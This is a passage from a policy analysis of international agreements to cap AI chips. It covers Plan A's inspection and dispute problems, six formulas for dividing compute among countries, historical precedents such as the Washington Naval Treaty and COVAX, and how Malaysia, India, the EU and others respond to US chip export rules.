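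The monitoring tools are not ready either. Astral Codex Ten expects that they would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours reports that they would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. For one with 10,000 H100s, which cost $340 million at release, that would be $340,000 to $3.4 million on the chips alone. Friedman is more pessimistic and cites the scenario's own assessment that many essential systems don't exist yet. Work on physical inspection, honest reporting and keeping the monitoring equipment from leaking secrets has not started or is behind schedule.

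Until chips can reliably report their own use, inspectors have to check them in person. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access, because an owner could defeat remote checks by not updating the chip's software. Such inspections are manageable for a few hundred giant data centres in America and China, but a heavier burden for Uruguay's 64 chips, where the inspector could easily cost more than the equipment. A small country would probably find it cheaper to put all its larger clusters in one building.

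Who the inspectors work for would matter at least as much. The MIRI draft gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, so Brazil might have to admit both countries' officials to the buildings where its companies and ministries keep their data. A right to inspect American and Chinese data centres in return would give Brazil some protection. Plan A partly provides for this by letting everyone check what everyone else is doing, but the right would be of limited use to a government without experts to carry out the inspections.

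### Who decides?

Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi gives in on condition that the United States bans the method too. In general, the scenario's countries ban a practice once it seems unsafe to "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)", so Kenya's opinion would count for very little.

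The critical essay argues that this misses the purpose of an international agreement. States sign treaties partly to replace raw power with procedures, as the World Trade Organization was meant to do for trade disputes. Without such procedures, a government can't know what it is agreeing to. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would welcome a better design, and that it thought even a loose arrangement was better than none. That is a fair reply about the danger from AI, but less of an answer for a country that would accept binding limits with no reliable way to contest them.

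Giving other countries real votes would be hard because those votes would decide any disagreement between the United States and China. China would expect Japan, Britain and Canada to side with the United States, which would in turn object to any members likely to side with China. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by starting with an executive council of only the two countries, which could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, but a country with neither, like Uruguay, would not.

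The two powers could also keep the parts of the plan that suit them and drop the rest. A commenter on the essay argues that for every plan that spreads power there is a nearly identical one that doesn't, and that the governments in charge would always prefer the second. The scenario's author replied that power can be spread to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be much better than one dictator with a superintelligence. This is probably true, but it does not show that the benefits for other countries would survive the negotiations. Those benefits are the easiest to cut because the countries that would lose them are not taking part. If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on how to split a fixed total of robots, they could both get more by leaving less for everyone else.

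### Would the deal happen, and would it last?

Plan A was written by people who don't expect it to happen. Kokotajlo puts their estimates at 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it, while Friedman reports 3 to 15 per cent. Kokotajlo also cites a chance of roughly 15 per cent that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. People in countries with hardly any vote would share that risk. He argues that they already face a larger one, because he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under the present race.

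Friedman cites *Plan A*'s estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors puts that chance at about 50 per cent by 2040, and the chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected at about 10 per cent. If the deal has a 3 to 20 per cent chance of starting and then an even chance of surviving, a country has only about a 1.5 to 10 per cent chance of still receiving the deal's benefits in 2040. These are guesses by people who favour the plan, and they could be far off in either direction.

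Friedman mainly doubts that the United States and China could agree on terms. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States would find hardest to make. If the deal kept the United States ahead, China would see it as containment. The critical essay also questions whether China would feel any need for a deal, given its lead in robots, batteries and electricity. Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until the stakes rose enough, and that during the Covid pandemic governments did things nobody had thought possible a few months earlier.

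Friedman also thinks the paper takes third countries for granted. It describes worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy", and Astral Codex Ten describes the chip-making countries outside the two powers as client states on short leashes. But Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control something the deal needs, and Friedman expects them to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. These four and the host countries are the most likely to get written commitments. Countries that only buy chips would have much less to bargain with.

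Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, mutual notice of large data centres, limited inspections of civilian sites and, in return, some relief from export controls. These steps are more likely than a grand bargain, but they would not guarantee chips for any other country. A buyer in Malaysia would still need an American licence, and if the relief let China buy more of Nvidia's output, the Malaysian buyer might wait longer.

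## By what rule could a limited supply be divided?

If governments agreed to cap the world's AI chips, they would have to decide how much of the total each country could have. Neither *Plan A* nor the MIRI draft has a formula for this. But governments have divided other scarce things, including battleships, emission rights and vaccines, and most of the rules they used would work for compute too. The same rules could apply to robots once negotiators agreed on what to count.

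### Six rules

In these formulas, C is the world cap in H100-equivalents and A is one country's allotment.

The least disruptive rule lets every country keep its present share:

A = C × (country's compute ÷ world compute)

One rule would give each country a share based on the chips it already has, which economists call grandfathering. Many emissions trading schemes started this way, giving companies free permits based on their past emissions, as Bornstein and Bedi explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026). The aim was to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. The argument for using grandfathering between countries is that those with the most chips could wreck an agreement by staying out, and this rule requires the least of them.

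Dividing the supply according to existing holdings would reward whoever bought first, including those who bought illegally. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI figures in the newsletter post *Weekly*. Counting smuggled chips would raise China's baseline to between 1.45 and 2.76 million, based on the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Excluding them would give China a reason to keep them hidden from inspectors. If governments expected a baseline date, they would rush to buy before it.

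Some emissions schemes use a benchmark instead. A steel company's permits depend on how much steel it makes and how much an efficient company would emit per ton, so wasteful producers run short of permits. Bornstein and Bedi think this encourages efficiency better than grandfathering does. A benchmark would be hard to use between countries, because there is no agreed unit of AI output and a country with almost no chips has almost no output to count.

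Dividing by economic size gives

A = C × (country's GDP ÷ world GDP)

The case for dividing the supply by GDP is that a larger economy has more work for AI to do and can better afford the chips and electricity. The United States has long argued that GDP should dominate the formula the International Monetary Fund uses for its members' quotas. A country's share would depend heavily on how GDP is measured. India produces about 3.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but about 8.5 per cent after adjusting for its lower prices.

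Dividing by population gives

A = C × (country's population ÷ world population)

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, made the best-known argument for a rule of this kind in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They held that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, so emission rights should be allocated in proportion to population. Their argument can extend to chip permits even though TSMC and Nvidia made the chips and nobody made the atmosphere, because a permit's value comes from the cap, which all the members create together. The buyer would still have to pay Nvidia for the hardware.

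The crudest rule treats all states alike:

A = C ÷ number of states

The supply could be divided equally among countries. The arguments for this are that states are legally equal and that every government needs some minimum of compute for its own hospitals, courts and defence. The AI Diffusion Rule set equal caps within its middle group of countries, so Malta had the same cap as India.

A weighted mix is what the IMF uses. Its quotas determine how much each member pays in, and largely its votes and how much it can borrow. The formula is

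(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. GDP blends market and price-adjusted figures, openness measures trade and other international payments, and variability measures how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest members. The IMF's board wanted a simple formula with no more than four variables, but members still disagree about the weights. European countries tend to defend the openness variable because they trade heavily with each other.

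The formula also isn't binding, because governments decide the actual quotas. China's is about 6.4 per cent of the total, although it produces more than 16 per cent of world output. IMF staff have explored distributing part of a quota increase by GDP alone, with limits on how much any member's share could fall. When the governors approved a 50 per cent increase in 2023, they raised every quota in the same proportion, so no member's share changed.

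Finally, governments could auction the permits. A country's allotment would then be

A = its buyers' spending on permits ÷ price of a permit

where the price is whatever makes demand equal to C. Economists like auctions because permits go to whoever can earn the most from them, and nobody has to agree on a baseline. *Plan A* would sell its permits this way. The drawback is that the ability to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so a Kenyan hospital would bid against Microsoft.

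### One total, divided six ways

Suppose the cap is 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The rules need these figures:

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of existing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 30.6 | 72% |
| China | 1,416 | 19.4 | 10% |
| India | 1,464 | 4.1 | 1% |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
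| UAE | 11 | 0.57 | 1% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Kenya | 58 | 0.14 | 0.01% |
| All others | 4,705 | 58.6 | 14.5% |

Population figures are United Nations estimates for 2025, and GDP figures are IMF estimates for the same year at market exchange rates. The American and Chinese shares of compute come from Epoch AI, but the other countries' shares are rough. Those for the UAE, the Netherlands and Brazil loosely follow their shares of listed supercomputer performance in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (0.7, 1.7 and 0.5 per cent). Not all of those machines are AI clusters. The shares for India and Kenya are guesses, though *LLM Harms* (2025) puts the whole of Africa below 1 per cent.

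The mix in the next table gives GDP a weight of 40 per cent, existing compute 30, population 20 and an equal share per state 10. In the auction column, American buyers are assumed to win 78 per cent of the permits, their share of new compute in the first half of 2026 according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. China is assumed to win 10 per cent, and the others to split the remaining 12 in proportion to their existing compute. All results are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

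| Country | Existing compute | GDP | Population | Equal per state | Mix | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,400 | 5,230 | 840 | 104 | 6,590 | 15,600 |
| China | 2,000 | 3,320 | 3,440 | 104 | 2,620 | 2,000 |
| India | 200 | 700 | 3,560 | 104 | 1,060 | 130 |
| Brazil | 100 | 390 | 520 | 104 | 300 | 67 |
| UAE | 200 | 97 | 27 | 104 | 115 | 130 |
| Netherlands | 200 | 220 | 44 | 104 | 170 | 130 |
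| Kenya | 2 | 24 | 140 | 104 | 49 | 1 |
| All others | 2,900 | 10,020 | 11,430 | 19,270 | 9,090 | 1,930 |

The American allotment varies 150-fold depending on the rule, and the Kenyan one varies by about as much. Countries without chip factories would also benefit from different rules, so they could not sustain a common demand for "a fair share" once someone proposed a formula. India would get 18 times as much by population as by existing compute, while the UAE would get less than a seventh as much. The Netherlands would get its largest share if the supply were divided by GDP.

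Giving every country the same number of chips produces the strangest results. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get ten H100s per person and need over 100 megawatts to run them. Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all the chips, would get nothing if the rule counted only the 193 members of the United Nations.

The auction column is the least certain, because export controls have held down China's purchases. In an open auction, Chinese companies would probably bid for far more than 10 per cent, and the price would rise for everyone else.

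### Old chips, new chips and growth

Under the GDP rule, the United States would have to switch off or give away almost two thirds of its chips. No American government is likely to agree to that. But world compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, so an agreement could leave existing chips alone and divide only the new ones.

Suppose the cap rises from 20 million to 52 million in the first year, and the members divide the extra 32 million by population. The United States keeps its 14.4 million and gets another 1.3 million. Its share falls to 30 per cent from 72, and to 14 per cent if the cap grows at the same rate in the second year, though it loses no chips. Washington would still object, since American compute would grow by only 9 per cent in the first year. But this would be a much easier request than asking Google to unplug its servers, and easier still if the weight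 on population rose gradually.

Growth also makes it important to state quotas as shares of the total. At the same pace, a fixed quota of 390,000 H100-equivalents for Brazil would shrink from 2 per cent of the total to about 0.1 per cent in three years. The total could also fall if a safety scare led the members to lower the cap, and a small country might then prefer a guaranteed minimum. An agreement could promise each country a share of the total but never less than a fixed amount.

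Countries that expect to need compute later may have neither the data centres nor the electricity to use it when the first permits go out, so the members could hold some permits back for them. The European Union's emissions trading system set aside 5 per cent of its allowances for new entrants between 2013 and 2020. The same share of 20 million H100-equivalents would be a million, enough to give 50 late starters 20,000 each. The reserve would need a date after which unused permits go to other countries, or they would sit idle while those countries wait, but the date should leave late starters enough time to prepare.

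### Trading permits, and sharing the money

If countries can trade permits, the formula has less effect on where the chips end up than on who gets paid. Under the population rule, Kenya would receive 140,000 permits. If it could use 10,000 and sold the rest at an illustrative price of $10,000 each, it would earn $1.3 billion, a little under 1 per cent of its GDP. American companies would have 14.4 million chips but permits for only 840,000, so at that price they would have to spend over $135 billion to keep all their chips running. The population rule would therefore transfer a large sum from the United States to India and other populous countries, and Congress would debate it as a transfer of money.

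Trading permits would let Kenya benefit before it had the power stations for a large data centre. But a government short of money could be tempted to sell its permits permanently just before they became far more valuable, and its successors would have to buy them back. The agreement could allow countries to lease permits for a year or two but not to sell them, or could require each country to keep a minimum for domestic use. It would probably also need to limit how many permits one company can hold, or the largest cloud companies could buy them just to keep them from competitors.

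An auction raises the same question of who receives the money. At $10,000 each, 20 million permits would bring in $200 billion. If each government auctioned the permits for data centres on its own territory, the United States would collect about $156 billion. If a common fund shared the income by population instead, India would get $36 billion, the United States $8 billion and Kenya $1.4 billion. Kenya would do about as well as under the population rule with trading, but it would have to bid for any chips it wanted.

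*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that *Plan A*'s permits amount to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. Companies would struggle to evade the tax because they pay before they build. The paper also notes that the permits spread only income, while ownership stays concentrated. If that income goes to the citizens of the country issuing the permits, no one else benefits. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxes on the use of AI, similarly argues that under ordinary taxation, countries with the chips and the AI companies can set tax rates on them, while other countries have little to tax.

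The EU has tried a compromise. Its members agreed that, from 2021, governments would receive 90 per cent of the carbon allowances for auction according to their past emissions, and the poorer members would receive the other 10 per cent. A chip agreement on the same pattern would leave most of the income with the countries that have the data centres.

### Does a data centre count against its host or its owner?

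Every formula assigns each chip to one country, but a chip in Abu Dhabi may belong to an American company that rents it to a French one. If the UAE received 500,000 B200s in a year under its arrangement with the United States, counting them by location would give it 1.15 million H100-equivalents, twelve times its allotment under the GDP rule. Counting them by owner would give it only G42's fifth, or 230,000, which is still over the limit. The other 920,000 would count against the United States.

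Host countries would generally prefer chips to count against the quota of the owner's country, since they could then attract foreign data centres without using up their own quotas. But they would have no right to the compute in those data centres. If chips counted against the host's quota instead, cloud companies might pay well to use the unused quotas of other countries. A foreign company could then fill a country's quota with chips that serve customers elsewhere. Companies would try to exploit either rule, by creating local subsidiaries if chips were counted by owner or by moving servers if they were counted by host.

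Dividing by owner would also assign most of the world's compute to the United States, since five American companies own 71 per cent of it by Epoch AI's estimate. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor location proves government control, which suggests a third option of counting the capacity each country has a contractual right to use. If Kenya hosted 10,000 foreign-owned chips and had guaranteed use of 2,000, only those 2,000 would count against its quota. This option comes closest to serving the purpose of a quota, but inspectors would have to read contracts as well as count chips.

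### What each party could win by bargaining

So far the choice of rule has looked like a matter of fairness. In a negotiation it also depends on what each party would do without a deal. The American mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this problem in 1950. If the parties can divide the value of a deal freely and bargain equally well, each gets

payoff = no-deal payoff + (total value of deal − sum of no-deal payoffs) ÷ number of parties

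Suppose that without a deal the United States can expect 50 points and China 30, and that a deal is worth 100 points to them combined. The gain is 20, so each gets 10 more, which gives the United States 60 and China 40. The points stand for everything a government cares about, including security, and the numbers are invented.

A third country, Kenya, has 1 point without a deal. The two powers can go ahead without it, so their fallback is now 60 and 40. If Kenya's membership adds only 0.3, perhaps because inspectors no longer have to look for hidden chips there, each of the three gains 0.1, which leaves Kenya with 1.1.

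Suppose the Netherlands, by contrast, has 2 points without a deal, and its refusal to control ASML's exports would cut the value of the American–Chinese deal from 100 to 88. The two powers would then get 54 and 34. Dutch cooperation restores the other 12 points, which are split equally among the three parties, so each gains 4 and the Netherlands ends up with 6. Its gain is 40 times Kenya's, although Kenya has three times as many people.

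The negotiating procedure can change the division more than any argument about fairness. If the agreement couldn't take effect until Kenya ratified it, the two powers could no longer fall back on a deal that excludes Kenya. The gain to divide would be 20.3 points, and Kenya's payoff would be almost 8. Small states therefore have good reason to want negotiations in a forum that decides by consensus, and large states have good reason to avoid one.

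Threats have the opposite effect. If the powers sanction countries that stay out, lowering Kenya's payoff outside the deal from 1 to 0.5, Kenya gets about 0.77 by joining. It would sign willingly but be worse off than if there had been no deal. The fact that every country has joined an agreement is therefore poor evidence that it benefits them all.

Real governments don't know each other's payoffs, and they sometimes reject an offer that would leave them better off because they find it insulting. The model also leaves out moral pressure, which has occasionally won concessions for weak states. The model is still a useful check on any formula. For example, the United States already has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, so it will need some other benefit to sign on to a rule that gives it 840,000.

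### Battleships, carbon, orbits and vaccines

The closest precedent for a cap among rivals is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan's to 315,000, and France's and Italy's to 175,000 each. These limits roughly followed existing strength, though the countries bargained over them. Japan had asked for seven tenths of the American tonnage. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams and learned that it would settle for six tenths, so the United States held out for that.

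The treaty worked for a while. The powers scrapped dozens of ships and kept broadly within their tonnage, but they shifted their rivalry to cruisers, whose total number the treaty did not limit. Japan resented its lower rank and gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The smaller naval powers had no allotment, and the League of Nations failed to extend the limits to them at a meeting in Rome in 1924. Chip quotas could similarly shift competition to whatever they leave uncounted, such as memory, and a fixed ranking would probably become just as hard to sustain.

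Emission permits show what goes wrong when shares are based on past levels. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries allowances for 2008–12, mostly set a little below their 1990 emissions. Russia's allowance equalled its 1990 level, but its economy had collapsed, leaving it with a huge surplus though it had done nothing for the climate. Canada was far over its limit and withdrew rather than buy allowances. The United States never ratified the protocol. Poorer countries had no caps and could sell credits from projects that cut emissions, but most of that money went to China and other large emerging economies, and very little to Africa. The EU's scheme gave away too many permits in its first period, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007.

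Satellite orbits are the best test of reserving a share for every country. In the 1970s and 1980s, most communications satellites used a single ring above the equator, which can hold only a limited number on the same frequencies. Developing countries feared that rich countries would fill it before poorer ones could afford a satellite. In 1977 and 1988, conferences of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, therefore gave countries their own positions and frequencies in certain bands. Under the 1988 plan, every member, whatever its size, got at least one position with 800 megahertz of bandwidth.

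The plans formally protected poor countries' claims, but many of those countries never launched a satellite. Companies mostly used other bands, where whoever files first has priority. By 2019, interference from newer systems had made some developing countries' reserved positions hard to use, and governments had to create a special procedure for them. Tonga did better outside the plans. It filed for 16 positions around 1990, kept six after other states protested, and rented them to foreign satellite companies. Rights it could lease were worth more to Tonga than rights it could only use itself, which is an argument for making chip permits tradable.

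COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, was to divide doses by population until each participating country had enough for 20 per cent of its people, and then by need. The formula was clear and most governments accepted it, but COVAX did not control the factories. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers early, and in March 2021 India restricted exports from the Serum Institute, COVAX's largest supplier, to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX had planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little under half of that. By then, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. COVAX had delivered close to 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but by that time the worst of the pandemic was over.

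A chip quota for Kenya could fail in the same way if it only gave permission to buy. Nvidia would fill its largest customers' orders first, and the permits might expire before any servers arrived. The quota would be worth little unless it came with reserved output at TSMC and a delivery date, or with the right to sell the permits to someone whose order was already in the queue.

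## What do countries without chip factories ask for?

Governments currently ask for things like licences that arrive on time, chips they can afford, or an assurance that the United States won't cut off their supply. None has had to ask for a share of a capped total yet, because no cap exists. Their demands depend mostly on what they already have. Countries that can't borrow cheaply want someone else to pay, for example, and those with half-built data centres want chips to fill them.

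Most countries want AI for defence, economic growth, public services or their own languages, which takes far fewer chips than trying to dominate the most advanced AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, compared national strategies and found that only the United States and China seek that dominance. Schwab and colleagues add that for many governments, a fair share of AI's benefits, including access to compute, is more pressing than its risks.

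### Data-centre hosts: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

The newest positions are responses to the American rule of November 2026, which requires licences for most chip sales to these four countries and Brazil.

Malaysia has the most at stake. Companies have invested nearly $100 billion in its data centres since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 alone (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The state of Johor, next to Singapore, has more than 8,500 megawatts of data centres in the pipeline. That is over half the capacity of all identifiable AI data centres in the world in 2024, although Johor's figure includes ordinary data centres and projects that companies may never build. Even before the rule came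 out, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for new projects had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

Malaysia's government first told operators to comply. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that it also asked Washington to explain the licences and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties, and promised to pass the answers on to all 117 approved projects. By 1 December it had also asked the US for the names of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials could not enforce the rule without records of these customers. Malaysia's own export permits don't provide those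 records, because they only cover companies that apply for them, which smugglers don't do. Nvidia and the US government may therefore know more about who owns the chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does.

The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he accepts an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he rejects any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Malaysia will probably lose few AI chips through the concession, because it packages and tests chips but does not fabricate advanced ones. Anwar was talking about manufacturing, so it is unclear whether he would defend Malaysian data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers,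 a practice the November rule restricts.

Malaysia's government has so far been cautious about renting. In November it was preparing an advisory to data centres about companies on American blacklists (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The New York Times had reported that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An advisory would warn operators about such customers without banning them, which fits a country that wants both American chips and Chinese tenants.

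Singapore's position is different because few of the chips it buys stay there. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that sales billed to Singapore made up 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used in the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage losing some of this trade. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

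Wong therefore offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Singapore had already let BIS inspect the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025. But he said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it would let American officials inspect companies but act only against those that break its own laws. On 17 November a Singaporean minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore. Two weeks later a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Helberg's praise did not grant a licence, but it suggests that Singapore could get easier terms for companies that pass a check, while the rule stays in place.

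Thai officials have been the calmest. The head of Thailand's investment board argued that the rule would not disadvantage the country because its main regional rivals face the same rule, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). He added that most large investors in Thailand's digital industry are American companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which the rule exempts.

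That leaves out TikTok, a very large Chinese investor. KSEV Radio's *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, puts TikTok's investment in Thailand this year at $24.6 billion, more than the roughly $22 billion represented by all 42 data centres the country counted in February. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, so the limits on Chinese customers could affect its plans, though the rule's exemption for recommendation systems may cover part of what TikTok does.

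As further reassurance, the commerce minister said that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, Bangkokbiznews reported. But this figure is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because the rule also covers AI chips shipped from Taiwan. Her ministry has asked Washington to clarify the criteria and exemptions.

Thai data-centre companies have more reason to worry than the investment board does. An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects them to pay more to check customers, wait longer for chips and lose some clients to American cloud companies. The source also thinks Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may switch to Chinese chips. The Thai government may not want to endanger its trade talks with Washington. In the same week as the chip rule, it reached the main terms of a trade deal and was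 seeking to cut an American tariff from 12.5 to 10 per cent, according to CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut* (2026).

Indonesia puts more weight on independence. In July 2026 a deputy minister said the country was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and accused other countries of using their chokepoints as weapons (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). Indonesia's main home-grown project is Sahabat-AI, a set of open language models for Indonesian and local languages. Chatham House notes that Nvidia is a partner, so even this attempt to reduce dependence relies on the dominant American supplier.

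Indonesia is a member of BRICS, the group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, but it has taken up the November rule with Washington rather than turning to Beijing. The communications minister said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). A few days later, the government was studying the rule's effects and preparing a diplomatic approach (Liputan6, *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi*, 2026). Indonesia's plans need foreign money as well as foreign chips, and a draft national roadmap for 2026–29 seeks investment in AI talent and infrastructure (Juwita, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026).

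### Buyers with money and energy: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The two Gulf states want very large numbers of chips soon, and they can pay for them. They have needed American licences since 2023, so they are used to bargaining with Washington. They complain mostly about speed, because approvals have covered far fewer chips than their 2025 deals set out.

The UAE has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for the American company OpenAI. One gigawatt could power about a million H100 chips. Chatham House describes the UAE as having sided with the United States. The clearest sign is that G42 decided, before the 2025 deal, to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments so it could keep working with American companies. The UAE is still a member of BRICS and trades heavily with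 China, but it has accepted that Washington will insist it choose between the United States and China on advanced chips.

Saudi Arabia has kept more of its options open. Its state-owned company Humain invests in Arabic language models and presents itself as independent of both American and Chinese AI, while Huawei's cloud business works with the government and Saudi telecoms companies. Chatham House finds it puzzling that a country building its own AI also depends heavily on Chinese infrastructure. But Saudi Arabia has mostly turned to the United States for its most advanced compute. In November 2025 Humain agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI, which would use it for its own models. The Saudi leadership evidently wants a large data centre in the country even when a foreign developer uses much of it.

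### Large states that want capacity at home and a say in the rules: India and Brazil

India wants cheap compute for its own companies and researchers, and a role in writing international rules. The government's IndiaAI Mission has gathered about 38,000 AI processors from private providers and rents them out at a subsidised rate of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In February 2026 it announced another 20,000. Once those arrive, the mission will have only about one processor for every 25,000 of India's 1.46 billion people. Chatham House connects India's plans to its digital public services, such as the identity system Aadhaar, and to uses in health care, farming and the country's many languages.

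In a budget decision the same month, India gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the rest of the world from data centres in India. This could bring far more chips into India than the IndiaAI Mission can buy, but American companies would own most of them, and many would serve customers abroad.

India also hosted a world summit on AI that month, where about 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration was voluntary and did not promise anyone chips. The head of the American delegation told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. India nevertheless joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, during the summit. It is moving closer to the United States on chips, partly because it distrusts China, its rival and neighbour.

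Brazil is more openly critical of American companies and unilateral American rules. President Lula has argued for putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and in July 2025 he hosted the BRICS leaders, who called for this in a joint statement. They also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. India, the UAE and Indonesia were also members, so the demand came from countries close to Washington as well as from others.

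Brazil's plan for AI sets aside about 23 billion reais, or roughly $4 billion, for 2024 to 2028. Redata, a temporary measure of September 2025, shows the government's priorities more clearly. It offered data centres tax relief on equipment if they made at least 10 per cent of their capacity available to the Brazilian market. A data centre with 20,000 H100s would have to make at least 2,000 of them available to Brazilian customers, who would still pay the market price but would not have to compete with buyers abroad for those chips.

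Brazil has been the quietest of the five countries on the November rule. According to *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026), Brazil says it is monitoring developments closely. The article is based on a statement by an investment adviser, so it is weak evidence of what the government is doing in private. Brazil does have something to lose, since in December 2025 TikTok announced a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará.

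### Rich allies that fear dependence: the EU, Switzerland, Britain and Canada

These governments do not currently need a licence under the general rules for chips, but they worry about what the American government could do later and about American companies' control over their data and cloud services. They are particularly concerned about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities require companies based in the United States to hand over data even if it is stored abroad, for example in a Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt.

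The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence while buying more American chips. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", public-private data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and align its security requirements with American ones. At the H100's release price, $40 billion would pay for about 1.2 million chips, more than twice what all five gigafactories would need. The United States promised only to try to make such exports easier.

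Three months later, the Commission opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft under its competition rules for digital markets. These investigations may be consistent with buying Nvidia's chips, because a European cloud company needs American chips to offer a serious alternative to the American clouds. Europeans also distrust China as a supplier. Chatham House mentions efforts to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek from German app stores over data protection.

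Switzerland would have faced a quota under the AI Diffusion Rule, although neighbouring Germany would not have. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre have since released Apertus, a language model whose data and training methods are public. Apertus reduces Swiss dependence on foreign models, but the country still depends on foreign hardware because they trained the model on the Alps supercomputer, which has over 10,000 Nvidia chips.

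Britain is more willing to use computers owned by others. Its plan distinguishes between compute that the state owns or allocates, private compute in Britain, and compute abroad that Britain can use through partners. Chatham House thinks that fully home-grown AI would be best for British security but is economically and practically unrealistic. Britain has fairly little public compute. Isambard-AI, the largest public machine when it opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 AI chips. Most of the larger projects come from American companies.

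Canada has set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars for its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which includes a public supercomputer and a fund that helps companies pay for computing time. In November 2025, a government white paper warned that foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada threaten the country's control over that data. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. Of these allies, Canada has perhaps come closest to asking for a joint position, but the partners it has in mind are other democracies.

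### Low-income states that ask for funded access

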